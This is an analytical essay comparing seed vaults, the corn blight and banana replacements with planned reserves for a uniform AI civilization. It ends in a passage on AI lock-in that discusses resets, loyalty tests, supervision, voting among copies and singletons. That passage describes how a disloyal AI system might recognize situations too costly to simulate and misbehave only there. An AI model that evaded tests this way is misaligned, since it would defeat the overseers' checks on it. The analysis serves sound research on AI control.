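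This argument is strongest for dangers that engineers can reproduce in advance and weaker for rare ones. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, and testing cannot cover a situation that nobody has thought to include. Repairs also require enough working copies to make and distribute them, and a faulty repair would reach every copy too.

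Better models have been found to make more similar errors, but they can still fail together less often because each one fails less often. If two models are each wrong on 30 percent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 15 percent of questions. If each model's error rate falls to 5 percent and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on about 3 percent.

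Today's models are also weak evidence about far more advanced ones. Many of them learned from overlapping public text by similar methods, and most of the measurements come from questions with a fixed set of answers. Kohli describes the results as a snapshot that future models may not match. More capable systems might find gaps in their own knowledge and collect new data to fill them, which could reduce shared errors. Or they might correct all the mistakes they can detect, leaving mainly mistakes that none of them can detect.

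Most of these studies compare different models, but a uniform civilization would consist of copies of one model. The closest comparison in Kim and colleagues' data is between two Meta models, one of which adds vision to an earlier text model. When both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

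## Planned reserves as a substitute for standing diversity

If copies of one design tend to fail together, a civilization made up of them needs a backup, which it could keep in storage. A stored backup reduces output much less in ordinary years than a standing minority of less productive types does, but somebody has to bring it into use in time.

### Four kinds of reserve

People use "reserve" for several arrangements that protect against different things.

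| Kind of reserve | Example from farming | What it protects against | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies of what is in use | The same hybrid seed in a second warehouse | Local losses, such as a fire | A weakness that all the copies share |
| Stocks of general resources | Grain, fuel and fertilizer | Temporary shortages, whatever the cause | Shortages that outlast the stock |
| Stored alternatives | A different variety in a seed vault | Shocks that one of the stored types happens to suit | Shocks that none of them suits, or that nobody recognizes in time |
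| Spare capacity to invent | Plant breeders with time and land to spare | New shocks that leave time for research | Fast shocks, and shocks that disable the researchers |

Spare copies are easy to make, though people can overestimate how much they protect. A second warehouse protects seed from a fire at the first, but it doesn't help if a new fungus kills the hybrid stored in both.

A stock of grain feeds people whether blight, drought or war destroyed the harvest, so its owners don't have to predict the cause. But it can replace lost harvests only temporarily. Stocks equal to three months' consumption last twenty months if a shock cuts supply by 15 percent, and three months if it stops supply altogether.

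Researchers need that time to find a new answer. Suppose their search takes $\tau$ years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any month while it continues. If stocks last $S$ years, the chance of success before they run out is

$$P = 1 - e^{-S/\tau}$$

If a search takes five years on average and stocks last two, the chance that the search succeeds before the stocks run out is 33 percent. Doubling the stocks or halving the average search time raises it to 55 percent. Evolutionary rescue similarly depends on whether useful mutations spread before the population dies out.

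Stored alternatives are the closest substitute for standing diversity because the different types already exist. Their owners don't have to invent anything during an emergency, but they still have to retrieve the right type and put it into use.

### The steps from storage to use

A stored alternative saves a population only if all of the following happen:

1. At least one stored type suits the new conditions.
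2. Somebody recognizes the shock and works out which stored type it calls for.
3. The store survives the shock, and its contents still work.
4. Whoever controls the store decides to release the alternative.
5. The alternative multiplies fast enough to take over before the population collapses.

Suppose fit, recognition and working order each have a probability of 0.9, and release and multiplication never fail. The population then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, chance of surviving one shock and about a 4 percent chance of surviving ten independent shocks. For a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten, each of the three probabilities would have to be about 99.65 percent. If release and multiplication also had a probability of 0.9 each, the population would survive one shock 59 percent of the time and ten shocks 0.5 percent of the time.

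The 4 percent figure assumes that the shocks are independent. If a reserve that worked once would work every time, the chance of surviving all ten shocks would stay at 73 percent. Real reserves probably fall between these extremes, since a badly built store may fail repeatedly, while a store that worked well against one disease can fail against a new one.

Adding alternatives helps up to a point. Suppose the store holds three types, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of fitting the shock and a 0.9 chance of being in working order. More than 99 percent of the time, at least one type will both fit and work. The chance of surviving one shock rises from 73 to 89 percent, and of surviving ten from 4 to about 33 percent. Even an unlimited number of types could not raise these chances above 90 and 35 percent, because all the types depend on the same act of recognition.

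Routine maintenance makes a stored item more likely to work when it is needed. If an item has a 2 percent chance each year of failing unnoticed, and its owners check it every ten years and replace it if necessary, the probability that it works at a random moment is about 0.91. Yearly checks would raise this to 0.99. After fifty years without a check, the chance that it still worked would be little more than one in three.

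Recognising a shock is harder to practise, because serious shocks are rare. Suppose one comes each century, and a monthly check detects it 90 percent of the time but gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. Over a century the checks will produce about twelve false alarms and at most one true one, so an alarm has a 7 percent chance of being genuine. Whoever controls the store would have good reason to wait for confirmation, even though waiting could be fatal if the alarm was real. They could act sooner if a release did little harm and was easy to reverse.

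### When copying is fast and recognition is slow

Software can complete the last step very quickly. Assume that one stored digital copy can double every hour, as a stored AI mind meant to guard an institution's goals might. After 30 hours there would be 2³⁰ copies, or slightly more than a billion. The total delay still has to be shorter than the time to collapse:

$$t_{\text{recognize}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{copy}} < t_{\text{collapse}}$$

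If recognition takes thirty days and the decision is immediate, copying accounts for 4 percent of the delay. Doubling the copying speed would save 15 hours, while halving the recognition time would save 15 days.

The 30-hour estimate also requires a working computer for every copy. If the supply of computers runs out at a million copies, doubling stops after about 20 hours, and further growth depends on how quickly people or machines can free up old computers or build new ones. Fast copying also makes a bad choice more dangerous, because a corrupted alternative would reach a billion copies just as quickly. The owners could pause after ten hours, when there were about a thousand copies, and test them for a day. The whole process would then take 54 hours, still far less than a month.

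Seeds multiply much more slowly. The US planted 26.8 million hectares of maize in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). Suppose a vault holds 300 seeds of a suitable variety, each seed yields 100 more in a season, and farmers sow 50,000 per hectare. Even if farmers replanted the whole harvest each season, they would need five seasons to produce enough seed for that area, so recognizing a danger to the crop quickly may not be enough.

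### Seeds that nobody has to release

Desert plants' dormant seeds work without anyone recognizing a shock or deciding to respond, because some germinate each year whatever the weather. If a standing or dormant type has the same 0.9 probability of suiting a shock, and enough individuals survive to rebuild the population, it saves the population 90 percent of the time instead of 73 percent.

A soil seed bank also renews itself, because good years replace the seeds that have sprouted. But it protects mainly against bad spells that end. Its seeds came from the plants that the drought killed, so if the climate became permanently dry, they would keep sprouting and dying until none remained. A vault can hold a different plant that thrives in dry conditions, but someone has to take it out. People could combine these advantages by bringing a few stored types into use each year, even when nothing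 seemed wrong. This would reveal storage failures and give people practice in using the types.

### How replacement worked in the corn blight

The 1970 corn blight is an encouraging case for planned reserves. Most of the crop had the susceptible Texas cytoplasm, yet the epidemic lasted only one year, which *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* calls remarkable.

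The alternative, corn with ordinary cytoplasm, still made up 10 to 15 percent of the crop, so it was never entirely in storage. The method that made the crop uniform also helped preserve this replacement. A male-sterile plant cannot pollinate itself, so seed companies needed ordinary, fertile versions of their breeding lines to produce more of the sterile ones.

Recognizing the danger took much longer than finding that replacement. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new race to 1961 in the Philippines, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt. A related disease also provided warnings. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), researchers noticed that plants with Texas cytoplasm were badly blighted while their male counterparts were little affected. They then planted pairs of inbred lines that differed genetically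 only in their cytoplasm, and found that the lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

Bauer reports that in 1969 Texas-cytoplasm corn proved susceptible to southern corn leaf blight in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote a "prophetic statement" about the crop in the spring of 1970. The seed for that year's planting had already been produced in the 1969 season, so even a correct warning could be too late for the 1970 harvest.

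Once the epidemic had made the danger obvious, the solution needed only one cycle of seed production, according to Pataky. In 1971 the areas hit hardest by the blight, including Illinois and Indiana, received a relatively large share of the resistant seed. By late August, less than 20 percent of the monitored Corn Belt acreage had moderate or severe blight, and only about 5 percent had severe blight, according to Bauer. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970, but the cool, dry summer gave the switch to resistant seed more time.

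North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* says that workers had to remove the tassels from the replacement corn by hand and that the hybrids performed less well. Farmers could accept these disadvantages because the replacement still produced a good crop. Bugwood Wiki's *Bipolaris maydis* reports that the race of fungus behind the epidemic is no longer considered a threat now that farmers grow corn with ordinary cytoplasm.

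### Reserves in several layers

The blight response relied on an industry that was already testing, multiplying and distributing new seed every year. Duvick argues in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* that this continual work protects crops far more than a glance at the fields would suggest. He worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, so he had an interest in defending breeders' record, but he also gave numbers from his 1981 survey of 125 US breeding programs for cotton, soybeans, wheat, sorghum and maize, 101 of which replied.

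For maize, the programs listed 454 hybrids already released to farmers, 7,642 in advanced trials and about 60,600 in preliminary trials. Traditional varieties and wild relatives were a further reserve. Material closer to release offered less diversity but needed less work before farmers could use it. Breeders could also make new hybrids from at least 2,800 well-tested inbred lines. Crossing every possible pair among just 500 of these lines would give 124,750 hybrids.

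Breeders also estimated that a successful variety lasted only seven to nine years, depending on the crop. Deltapine 16, the leading cotton variety of 1970, fell from 26 percent of the planted area to 1 percent by 1980. Duvick called this turnover "genetic diversity in time", since a crop can be fairly uniform in any one year and still change substantially over a decade. Turnover also gives seed companies regular practice in releasing and multiplying alternatives, which they would not get from keeping seed in an unopened vault.

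Alternatives can also come from other regions. In the spring of 1981, heavy rain delayed planting in southern Ohio and Indiana until the usual hybrids could no longer mature before frost. Seed companies brought in faster-maturing hybrids, and farmers still harvested a sound crop. Those hybrids were already in use elsewhere, so this reserve depended on different regions growing different hybrids.

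Breeders often found resistance to new diseases in varieties they already knew well. When sorghum downy mildew began to attack maize in south Texas, several ordinary Corn Belt lines were resistant, but a series of lines from Caribbean and Central American landraces (traditional varieties that farmers had selected) had no resistance. Exotic types are therefore not always the best source of resistance, although breeders in Duvick's survey said they needed gene banks for diseases that overcame all their current lines.

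Duvick's examples come mostly from successful searches, and the diseases left enough of the crop alive to support farmers and breeders during those searches. Counting varieties can also overstate the protection they give. The National Research Council cites the objection that many varieties share ancestors, so a longer list does not necessarily mean greater genetic diversity. Replacement varieties may be unavailable in countries with few breeding or seed production programs.

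Even an available replacement may go unused. Indian authorities stopped recommending the wheat variety Sonalika because it was susceptible to leaf rust, but the National Research Council cites it as a variety that farmers kept growing after experts warned against it. Farmers who have had good harvests every year have little reason to switch before the disease arrives, and experts who recognize the danger may not be able to make that decision for them.

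### Bananas and the second replacement

Export bananas show what can happen when the replacement becomes as uniform as the original crop. Commercial growers propagate bananas by cloning, so the plants of a variety are nearly identical. Until the mid-twentieth century, the export trade depended mainly on one variety, Gros Michel. A soil fungus that causes Panama disease spread through plantations in Central America and the Caribbean. It could survive in the soil for decades, so growers could not solve the problem by replanting Gros Michel.

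Cavendish bananas resisted the strain of Panama disease that killed Gros Michel plants, and eventually replaced Gros Michel in the export trade. The switch was largely complete only in the 1960s, decades after growers recognized the disease. For much of that time, companies moved to fresh land and kept planting Gros Michel. Using a stored plant can also first require changes to the system around it. Cavendish fruit bruised more easily, so exporters had to switch from shipping whole bunches to packing bananas in boxes.

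Nearly all exported bananas are now Cavendish, and a newer strain of the fungus, Tropical Race 4, can kill them. It had damaged plantations in Asia for decades before Colombia confirmed its arrival in 2019. Growers know about the danger but have no replacement ready that matches Cavendish in yield, shipping and taste. Cavendish stopped being the reserve when it became the main crop, so anyone who releases a stored alternative on this scale needs to start preparing the next one.

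A replacement that solves the current problem may be vulnerable to a different one. The National Research Council notes that black Sigatoka, a destructive leaf disease, did not reach bananas in Latin America until the 1970s. By then exporters had already switched to Cavendish, which is susceptible to the disease.

### The withdrawals from Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds duplicates of seed collections from around the world. It opened in 2008 and contained 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Its first major test came from the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), whose genebank was near Aleppo, Syria.

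Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA sent the vault 116,476 samples, about 83 percent of its Syrian collection. By 2015 the war had made it impossible to run the genebank, and ICARDA began to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. ICARDA lists three rounds of withdrawals that together emptied its original deposit.

| Year | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
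| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All years | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Staff sowed the first seeds in November 2015, two months after withdrawing them, and harvested new seed in 2016. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) reports that staff returned fresh duplicates of more than 20,000 samples in 2017. By October 2019 they had sent back 71,229, equal to about 61 percent of the number withdrawn. Seeds from the first two rounds germinated well, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). Counting duplicates held elsewhere, ICARDA lost only 1,657 of its 141,052 samples to the war, according to the Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard*.

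In this rescue, the vault served ICARDA as a store of spare copies. The war had made one site unusable but created no weakness in the seeds, so ICARDA needed the same collection somewhere else. It did not have to find out which sample suited a new disease, and the war was obvious. The case is therefore good evidence that seeds can survive storage and that staff can release and multiply them, but it provides little evidence about whether people would recognize a new threat or find a reserve that suited it.

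The shock was also slow. ICARDA sent 14,363 of the samples after the war had begun, which it could not have done if the genebank had burned down on the first day. The people who knew the collection survived, and Zakaria Kehel of ICARDA told Nature Middle East (2020) that it was easy to move experienced staff from Aleppo to Lebanon.

Nature Middle East reports that Kehel also said ICARDA had not made its deposits with political instability in mind. Spare copies in a distant place can help against local disasters that nobody anticipated. But as of 2019, ICARDA was the only genebank that had needed to withdraw its seeds, so the vault's record consists of a single case.

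### What a stored type misses

A seed in cold storage stays much the same while the world outside changes. The National Research Council explains that a variety's resistance to a disease usually "breaks down" because the disease has evolved a way around it, not because the variety has changed. A variety that was resistant when it entered a vault may therefore be susceptible when it comes out, even if every seed germinates.

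Gradual change in the climate can have a similar effect. Suppose a crop's success follows a bell-shaped curve with a width of 2 degrees around its best temperature, and that the climate warms by 0.03 degrees a year. A stored variety that suited the climate perfectly when it entered the vault then loses success according to

$$\text{relative success after } t \text{ years} = \exp\left(-\frac{(0.03\,t)^2}{2 \times 2^2}\right)$$

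After 30 years the stored variety has 90 percent of its original success, but after 100 years it has 32 percent and after 200 years only about 1 percent. The early loss is easy to overlook because it is slow. A variety that farmers grow and select every year might keep up with the warming if it had enough heritable variation.

Farming also changes, so a stored variety may contain the right gene without being ready to plant. Modern fields are dense and heavily fertilized, and many older varieties grown in them fall over, develop poor roots or become sterile, according to the National Research Council. Before breeders can use a gene from an older variety, they usually have to cross it repeatedly into modern varieties.

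Records matter as much as the seeds. Breeders complained to the National Research Council that poor descriptions forced them to screen large numbers of genebank samples "more or less blindly". In Duvick's survey, only 43 percent of breeders were fully satisfied with the US collections, and some said collections were losing samples because there was too little money to renew them. The National Academies committee found that many collections had never been adequately managed.

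Written records don't preserve all the skills needed to use a reserve. A breeder who works with a variety learns when to sow it, how it responds to stress and which apparent faults are harmless. If everyone with that experience retires, their successors have to relearn it, perhaps during an emergency. The switch to Cavendish bananas required new skills in growing, packing and shipping. Such skills are most easily lost when a reserve is so reliable that nobody has to handle it.

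### Vaults and farmers' fields

Farmers who keep growing a variety can see its faults, select better plants and supply seed at short notice. *A global perspective of the richness and evenness of traditional crop variety* reports that in some farming communities a few varieties dominate and most of the others are rare, which may mean that farmers keep the rare ones as insurance. In other communities the shares are more even, possibly because farmers use different varieties for different current needs. The study also found that farmers on small farms help to maintain diversity by each choosing distinct varieties.

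The even pattern is probably easier to sustain, because each variety is useful now. A farmer who grows a less profitable variety only as insurance bears the cost every year, while everyone benefits if it is needed. Unless somebody pays for that benefit, farmers have good reason to drop the variety. IATP's *Strategies for the Conservation of Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* argues that the farm is a crop's natural habitat, but reports that only 20 percent of the maize varieties recorded in Mexico in 1930 still exist. China had 10,000 wheat varieties in 1949 and 1,000 by 1970. These losses are a reason both to support farmers who maintain diversity and to keep duplicates where their survival does not depend on market prices.

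A vault protects types that would lose every competition in ordinary years. Natural selection can remove dormancy from a plant population during a long run of good years, and farmers can abandon a disease-resistant variety while the disease is absent, but neither process affects seeds sealed in a vault. Vaults can also hold far more types than farmers could afford to grow, and a distant vault can survive a war or drought that ruins the fields.

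Diversity in the field does not guarantee safety. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but chestnut blight destroyed nearly all of them because they shared a susceptibility to the fungus. Traditional fields also suffered epidemics, although their mixture of plants could limit the losses.

Fields can supply vaults with seed that has adapted to current conditions, and vaults can replace varieties that fields have lost. Given the warming figures above, taking a fresh sample from the field every thirty years would limit a stored variety's loss of success to about 10 percent, if somebody was still growing it.

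## Could a uniform AI civilization survive on reserves?

The breeders and farmers who decide when to open a seed vault are immune to the diseases that attack their crops. A uniform AI civilization would have no decision-makers with this kind of protection, because copies of a single design would look after its reserves, watch for danger and decide what to release.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that such a civilization could last. They claim that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would start with uncontested military and economic power. They say little about how likely anyone is to build it. Their argument doesn't require all the institution's AI systems to share a design, but it relies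 heavily on copying, resetting and checking minds, which should be easiest in a uniform civilization.

### Preserving a goal

A written constitution leaves many questions open, because nobody can ask its dead authors about a dilemma they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the goal in a digital mind that has studied it thoroughly and can answer such questions. Error correction would protect the stored mind from small hardware faults. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of damage between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of eleven about four times in ten billion.

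Calculations can go wrong too, so the institution would repeat each step on several pieces of hardware and use the most common result. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a billion raises it by about half.

To survive larger accidents, such as earthquakes, the institution would keep copies of everything important in many places and replace any site it lost. Only destruction across the whole world at about the same time could then end it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. At that constant rate, a civilization would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, so their case depends on AI systems being hardier than people. They give good reasons to think AI systems would be,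 since these systems don't eat crops or catch biological diseases. If the risk were a tenth as high, the chance of lasting a million years would be 90 percent.

### Preventing drift

Error correction cannot stop a mind from changing its goals as it learns. The institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original mind for each difficult decision and tell it only what it needed to know. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, in case the order affected their judgment. Systems doing routine work could return frequently to a tested state. Systems that needed long experience would work under less experienced supervisors, who might not follow every detail but could block a catastrophic action.

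The institution could also test loyalty by placing copies in simulated crises and examining their internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some situations are too expensive or difficult to simulate, and that a disloyal system might recognize those situations and misbehave only in them. They suggest extra supervision in those situations. They also warn that frequent resets and some of these tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and perhaps to AI systems.

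Many copies with slightly different backgrounds could vote to guard against random drift. If each of 101 copies has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is far below one in a billion billion. But voting makes things worse if the same misleading argument persuades most copies. If each copy has a 60 percent chance of accepting it, the majority will accept it about 98 percent of the time.

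Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to counter drift that is effectively random. If an input systematically led copies astray, the institution could usually find out why and change the design. If not, it could keep its systems away from that input. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy, or even all technological and social progress. That would protect its goals, but the institution would lose its capacity to invent, the only reserve that can produce an answer nobody has stored.

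### Confidence, exceptions and concessions

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption "solid". They are less certain that AI systems would have the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They say this possibility should be given a probability of at least 20 percent. Besides alien civilizations, the limits they recognize are the exhaustion of usable resources and physical events that disrupt the whole universe. Even on assumptions favourable to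 alien life, they expect first contact to be billions of years away.

They also concede that errors are independent only when they are small hardware faults. A meteor that hits a computer damages every digit in it at once. Copies elsewhere would survive the meteor, but they would not survive a flaw in their shared design.

Their main uncertainty about whether hostile groups could threaten the institution concerns cyberattacks. A hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralized world but not in a decentralized one. The institution could reduce this risk by isolating some sites and delaying their updates. A site that installed updates ten years late would avoid any faulty update whose effects appeared in that time. The delay would not help if attackers exploited a flaw in the original design.

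### Copied minds and the singleton

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how groups of whole brain emulations, software that reproduces the workings of particular human brains, might come to dominate an economy. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state when it is most alert, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. It could also test a saved mind's loyalties exhaustively, make any number of copies and replace each one before its values had time to change.

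Superorganisms could also tolerate losses that individuals who care about their own survival would find unbearable. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its enemy but will lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. A superorganism could treat this as an ordinary round of deletion and rebuild from the survivors. Replacing the losses would take only 3.3 doublings, provided that the survivors still worked and could build new hardware, so it could not recover this way from a flaw that disabled every copy.

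Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms and thought they could make a singleton easier to form. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the highest level of the world. In 2004 Bostrom argued that unrestrained evolution could gradually eliminate what we value. For example, digital minds that spent time on humour or enjoyment might lose to minds that only worked. He concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be globally coordinated control over evolution, which would require a singleton.

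Natural selection favors types that reproduce, whether or not anyone would want them to prevail. A diverse civilization whose members competed freely might therefore survive every shock and still stop serving the purpose its founders built it for.

But a single power may not be the only way to prevent this. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers when competition might produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming, which spread because farming societies could support more people and take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were often less healthy. A world government could stop such pressures, but so could strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders that let each society ignore its competitors. In the last two cases, many different societies could persist without competition deciding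 how they all lived.

### Specialists that cannot merge

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, that if copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A civilization that allows only brief copies of a single central version would then innovate much less. Suppose one specialist scores 10 at repairing machines and 4 at forecasting, a second scores the reverse, and the best all-rounder scores 8 at both. Using only the all-rounder lowers performance at each task from 10 to 8. It also prevents specialists from gaining the experience that might have raised their scores to 11.

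Shulman's account allows for more experimentation than this objection suggests. A superorganism could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways and use the most successful as templates for the next generation. Although Shulman has it delete the others to free computing power, it could first save a copy of each unusual one as a reserve of alternatives, which would take little storage. But this variety would last only as long as someone kept providing resources for experiments, and each experiment would select for whatever its tests measured.

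*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution could ban rival AI systems, so its own would not need to be as efficient as possible. This greatly weakens Hanson's objection where rivals are concerned. It helps less against other threats, because banning competitors doesn't make an asteroid or a hidden flaw easier to deal with.

Hanson also doubts that shared values are easy to maintain. In a large mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else it has learned, so parts that adapt to different conditions may develop different values. Evolution and human organizations have achieved close agreement within a brain or a small team, but much less across a species or a nation. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the coordination that Shulman wants. He does expect some uniformity, since all the workers in a given range of tasks might be copies of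 one intensively trained mind. Such an economy would have many lineages, each internally uniform.

### Too little variety among cultures

In his later *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that the world needs enough variety and selection among whole cultures to keep up with changes in the environment and with random drift in cultures' norms. Members of a culture can't easily vary its shared norms one at a time, so improving them depends on some cultures succeeding while others fail. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often eliminated those that adapted badly. He thinks a single elite culture now dominates the world, while the economy doubles in less than twenty years and cultures hardly ever die.

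His main example of harm is falling fertility, which is weak evidence for the whole theory because such a broad trend has many possible causes. He describes the drift towards harmful norms as plausible but not obvious.

He is also unsure how the argument applies to AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects selection to be much stronger if people can copy digital minds freely, because wages would fall until many minds could barely pay for their computers. Cheap communication would reduce variety among digital cultures, but variety might increase if groups manage the transition from biological to digital minds differently. He sees no reason to expect a different natural rate of drift. He adds that strict human control might prevent AI systems from forming separate cultures.

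A uniform civilization would have almost no variety or selection among cultures, so by Hanson's account it would have to keep both drift and environmental change close to zero. Resets might control drift. If the civilization halted progress, it would stop changing its own surroundings, but it could not stop changes from outside.

A change that raises average performance can also slow discovery. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model people who learn by copying the most skilled person available. Let $\alpha$ be the average loss in copying and $\beta$ the spread of the results. In their model, the average learner and the best of $N$ learners differ from the person they copied by

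$$\text{average} = -\alpha + 0.58\,\beta, \qquad \text{best} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.58 + \ln N)$$

In the model, using AI as a helper reduces $\alpha$ by 20 percent and $\beta$ by 5 percent, while using it as a replacement for one's own work halves both. The table applies these reductions to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people that starts with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best learner |
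|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Helper | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Replacement | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Using AI as a replacement is best for the average learner, but it produces the smallest advance by the best learner, whom the next generation will copy. In the paper's simulations, populations that used AI this way led at first and fell behind after 18 generations. When individuals imitated more successful individuals, only replacement survived. Competition between groups with strong boundaries could favour the helper strategy instead.

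These results depend on assumptions about how AI affects human learning, so they cannot predict how AI minds would learn from one another. But they show how a planner who looked only at average outcomes could remove the variation that later improvements depended on. A planner who understood this could deliberately protect the variation, without any competition between groups.

Good planning has its own dangers. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that stronger governance would make places with harmful goals deteriorate faster and places with adaptive goals improve faster. He expects this wider range of outcomes to be beneficial in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. A single civilization would not get this benefit, because it has only one outcome and the benefit depends on better places spreading from among many.

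### Whether one power would stay united

Wolf Tivy, writing in Palladium, doubts that a singleton could last long. He argues that any large system needs specialized parts, such as an army, an intelligence service and industries, whose practical interests come to conflict. An outside enemy can force these parts to cooperate, but a power that controls everything has none. He therefore expects its parts to become factions that compete and sometimes go to war. *Will World Government Rot?* raises a milder concern, that politics turns towards internal conflicts as external competition weakens.

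Tivy also argues that success changes the world until the original values no longer fit it. He gives the example of American liberty, which was clear in the eighteenth century but has since become ambiguous. In his view, a system cannot solve this problem by calculation, because some ideas can be tested only by living with them. It can only create varied descendants and let the environment select among them.

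His evidence comes mainly from human minds and states. People have interests of their own, and officials die and leave power to successors who may disagree with them. Copies with the same goal would have fewer reasons to form factions, and the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could replace a department that began to serve itself with a fresh copy. The institution could also avoid some changes in meaning by refusing to change the world.

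Tivy also appeals to mathematics, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. These results make a complete proof of stability unlikely, but a system can be reliable without one, as ordinary computers are. But over very long periods, even a rare kind of failure becomes likely, as with natural disasters.

The civilization's goals could also change without any factions forming. All the copies could gradually come to misinterpret their goal in the same way and remain united. Tivy's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that unity would be permanent, but even if the argument is wrong, a permanently united civilization would not be safe from this kind of change.

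Outside societies can threaten a civilization, but they can also preserve technologies it has abandoned. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts how Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation and began to adopt them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan could recover the technology because other societies had kept developing it. A civilization that covered the whole world would have to preserve every abandoned option itself.

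### Shared goals with different designs

A civilization could keep one set of goals but pursue them with many designs and methods. Some AI systems might learn from different data, run on different hardware or reason in different ways. This would avoid much of the risk from a flaw in any single design and let specialists keep what they had learned without having to merge. Different designs might also notice different problems and respond to them differently.

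Using several designs would not protect the civilization from a mistake in the goal itself, and all the designs could still depend on one source of instructions, one method of testing or one network. In ordinary times, some designs would be less productive than the best, and the civilization would have to divide its testing among all of them.

Shulman describes a partial version of this arrangement. Two nations that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, could enforce a treaty through joint teams drawn from both lineages. Each member could raise an alarm independently. The members would share a limited task but remain different, so a flaw in one lineage would be less likely to stop the whole team from raising an alarm.

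Resets would remove some of the variety that this middle course needs. If every system returned to the same saved mind, differences would last only until the next reset. Finnveden and colleagues count this loss of variation as an advantage in one case, because something like a computer virus would have little variation to evolve from. Each lineage could instead return to its own saved state, which would preserve differences between designs but still erase whatever the lineage's members had learned since the last save.

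The effect of loyalty tests on variety depends on what they measure. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that supervisors could check whether a system intends to do what a central interpreter of the goal wants. This would leave room for different methods, unless supervisors also treated unfamiliar reasoning as a warning sign even when it was harmless.

Small errors in testing could remove variety without anyone intending it. Suppose 20 percent of a civilization's systems have unusual but loyal designs, and each round of testing wrongly rejects 5 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the ordinary ones. If copies of the systems that passed replace those that failed, the unusual share falls to about 2.4 percent after fifty rounds.

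The civilization could prevent this by replacing each rejected system with a fresh copy from the same lineage. This would guarantee every approved design a minimum share, much as the fixed-share algorithm returns some weight to every option. The rule would also protect a design that really had become disloyal, so supervisors would need a way to remove a whole lineage after a careful investigation. They might do best to seek agreement from members of several other lineages first.

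Tivy's argument about factions is a more serious problem for a varied civilization than for a uniform one. He points out that people often have to build whole technological systems before they can compare them, and that the rival systems then compete for space and resources. Designs with the same ultimate goal could still disagree about which of them served it best. Guaranteeing each design a share of the resources would lower the stakes, since none would have to defeat the others to survive, but they could still dispute the rest.

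### Four shocks

Whether reserves are enough depends on the shock. The table compares four kinds of protection against four shocks. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI civilization could survive an asteroid winter on energy sources other than the sun. The table's other judgments are inferences from biology, the theory of regulation and the history of crops.

| Shock | Spare copies and stocks | Stored alternatives | Versatile minds | Standing diversity |
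|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid winter | Enough, if supplies last | Not needed | Useful for repairs | Not needed |
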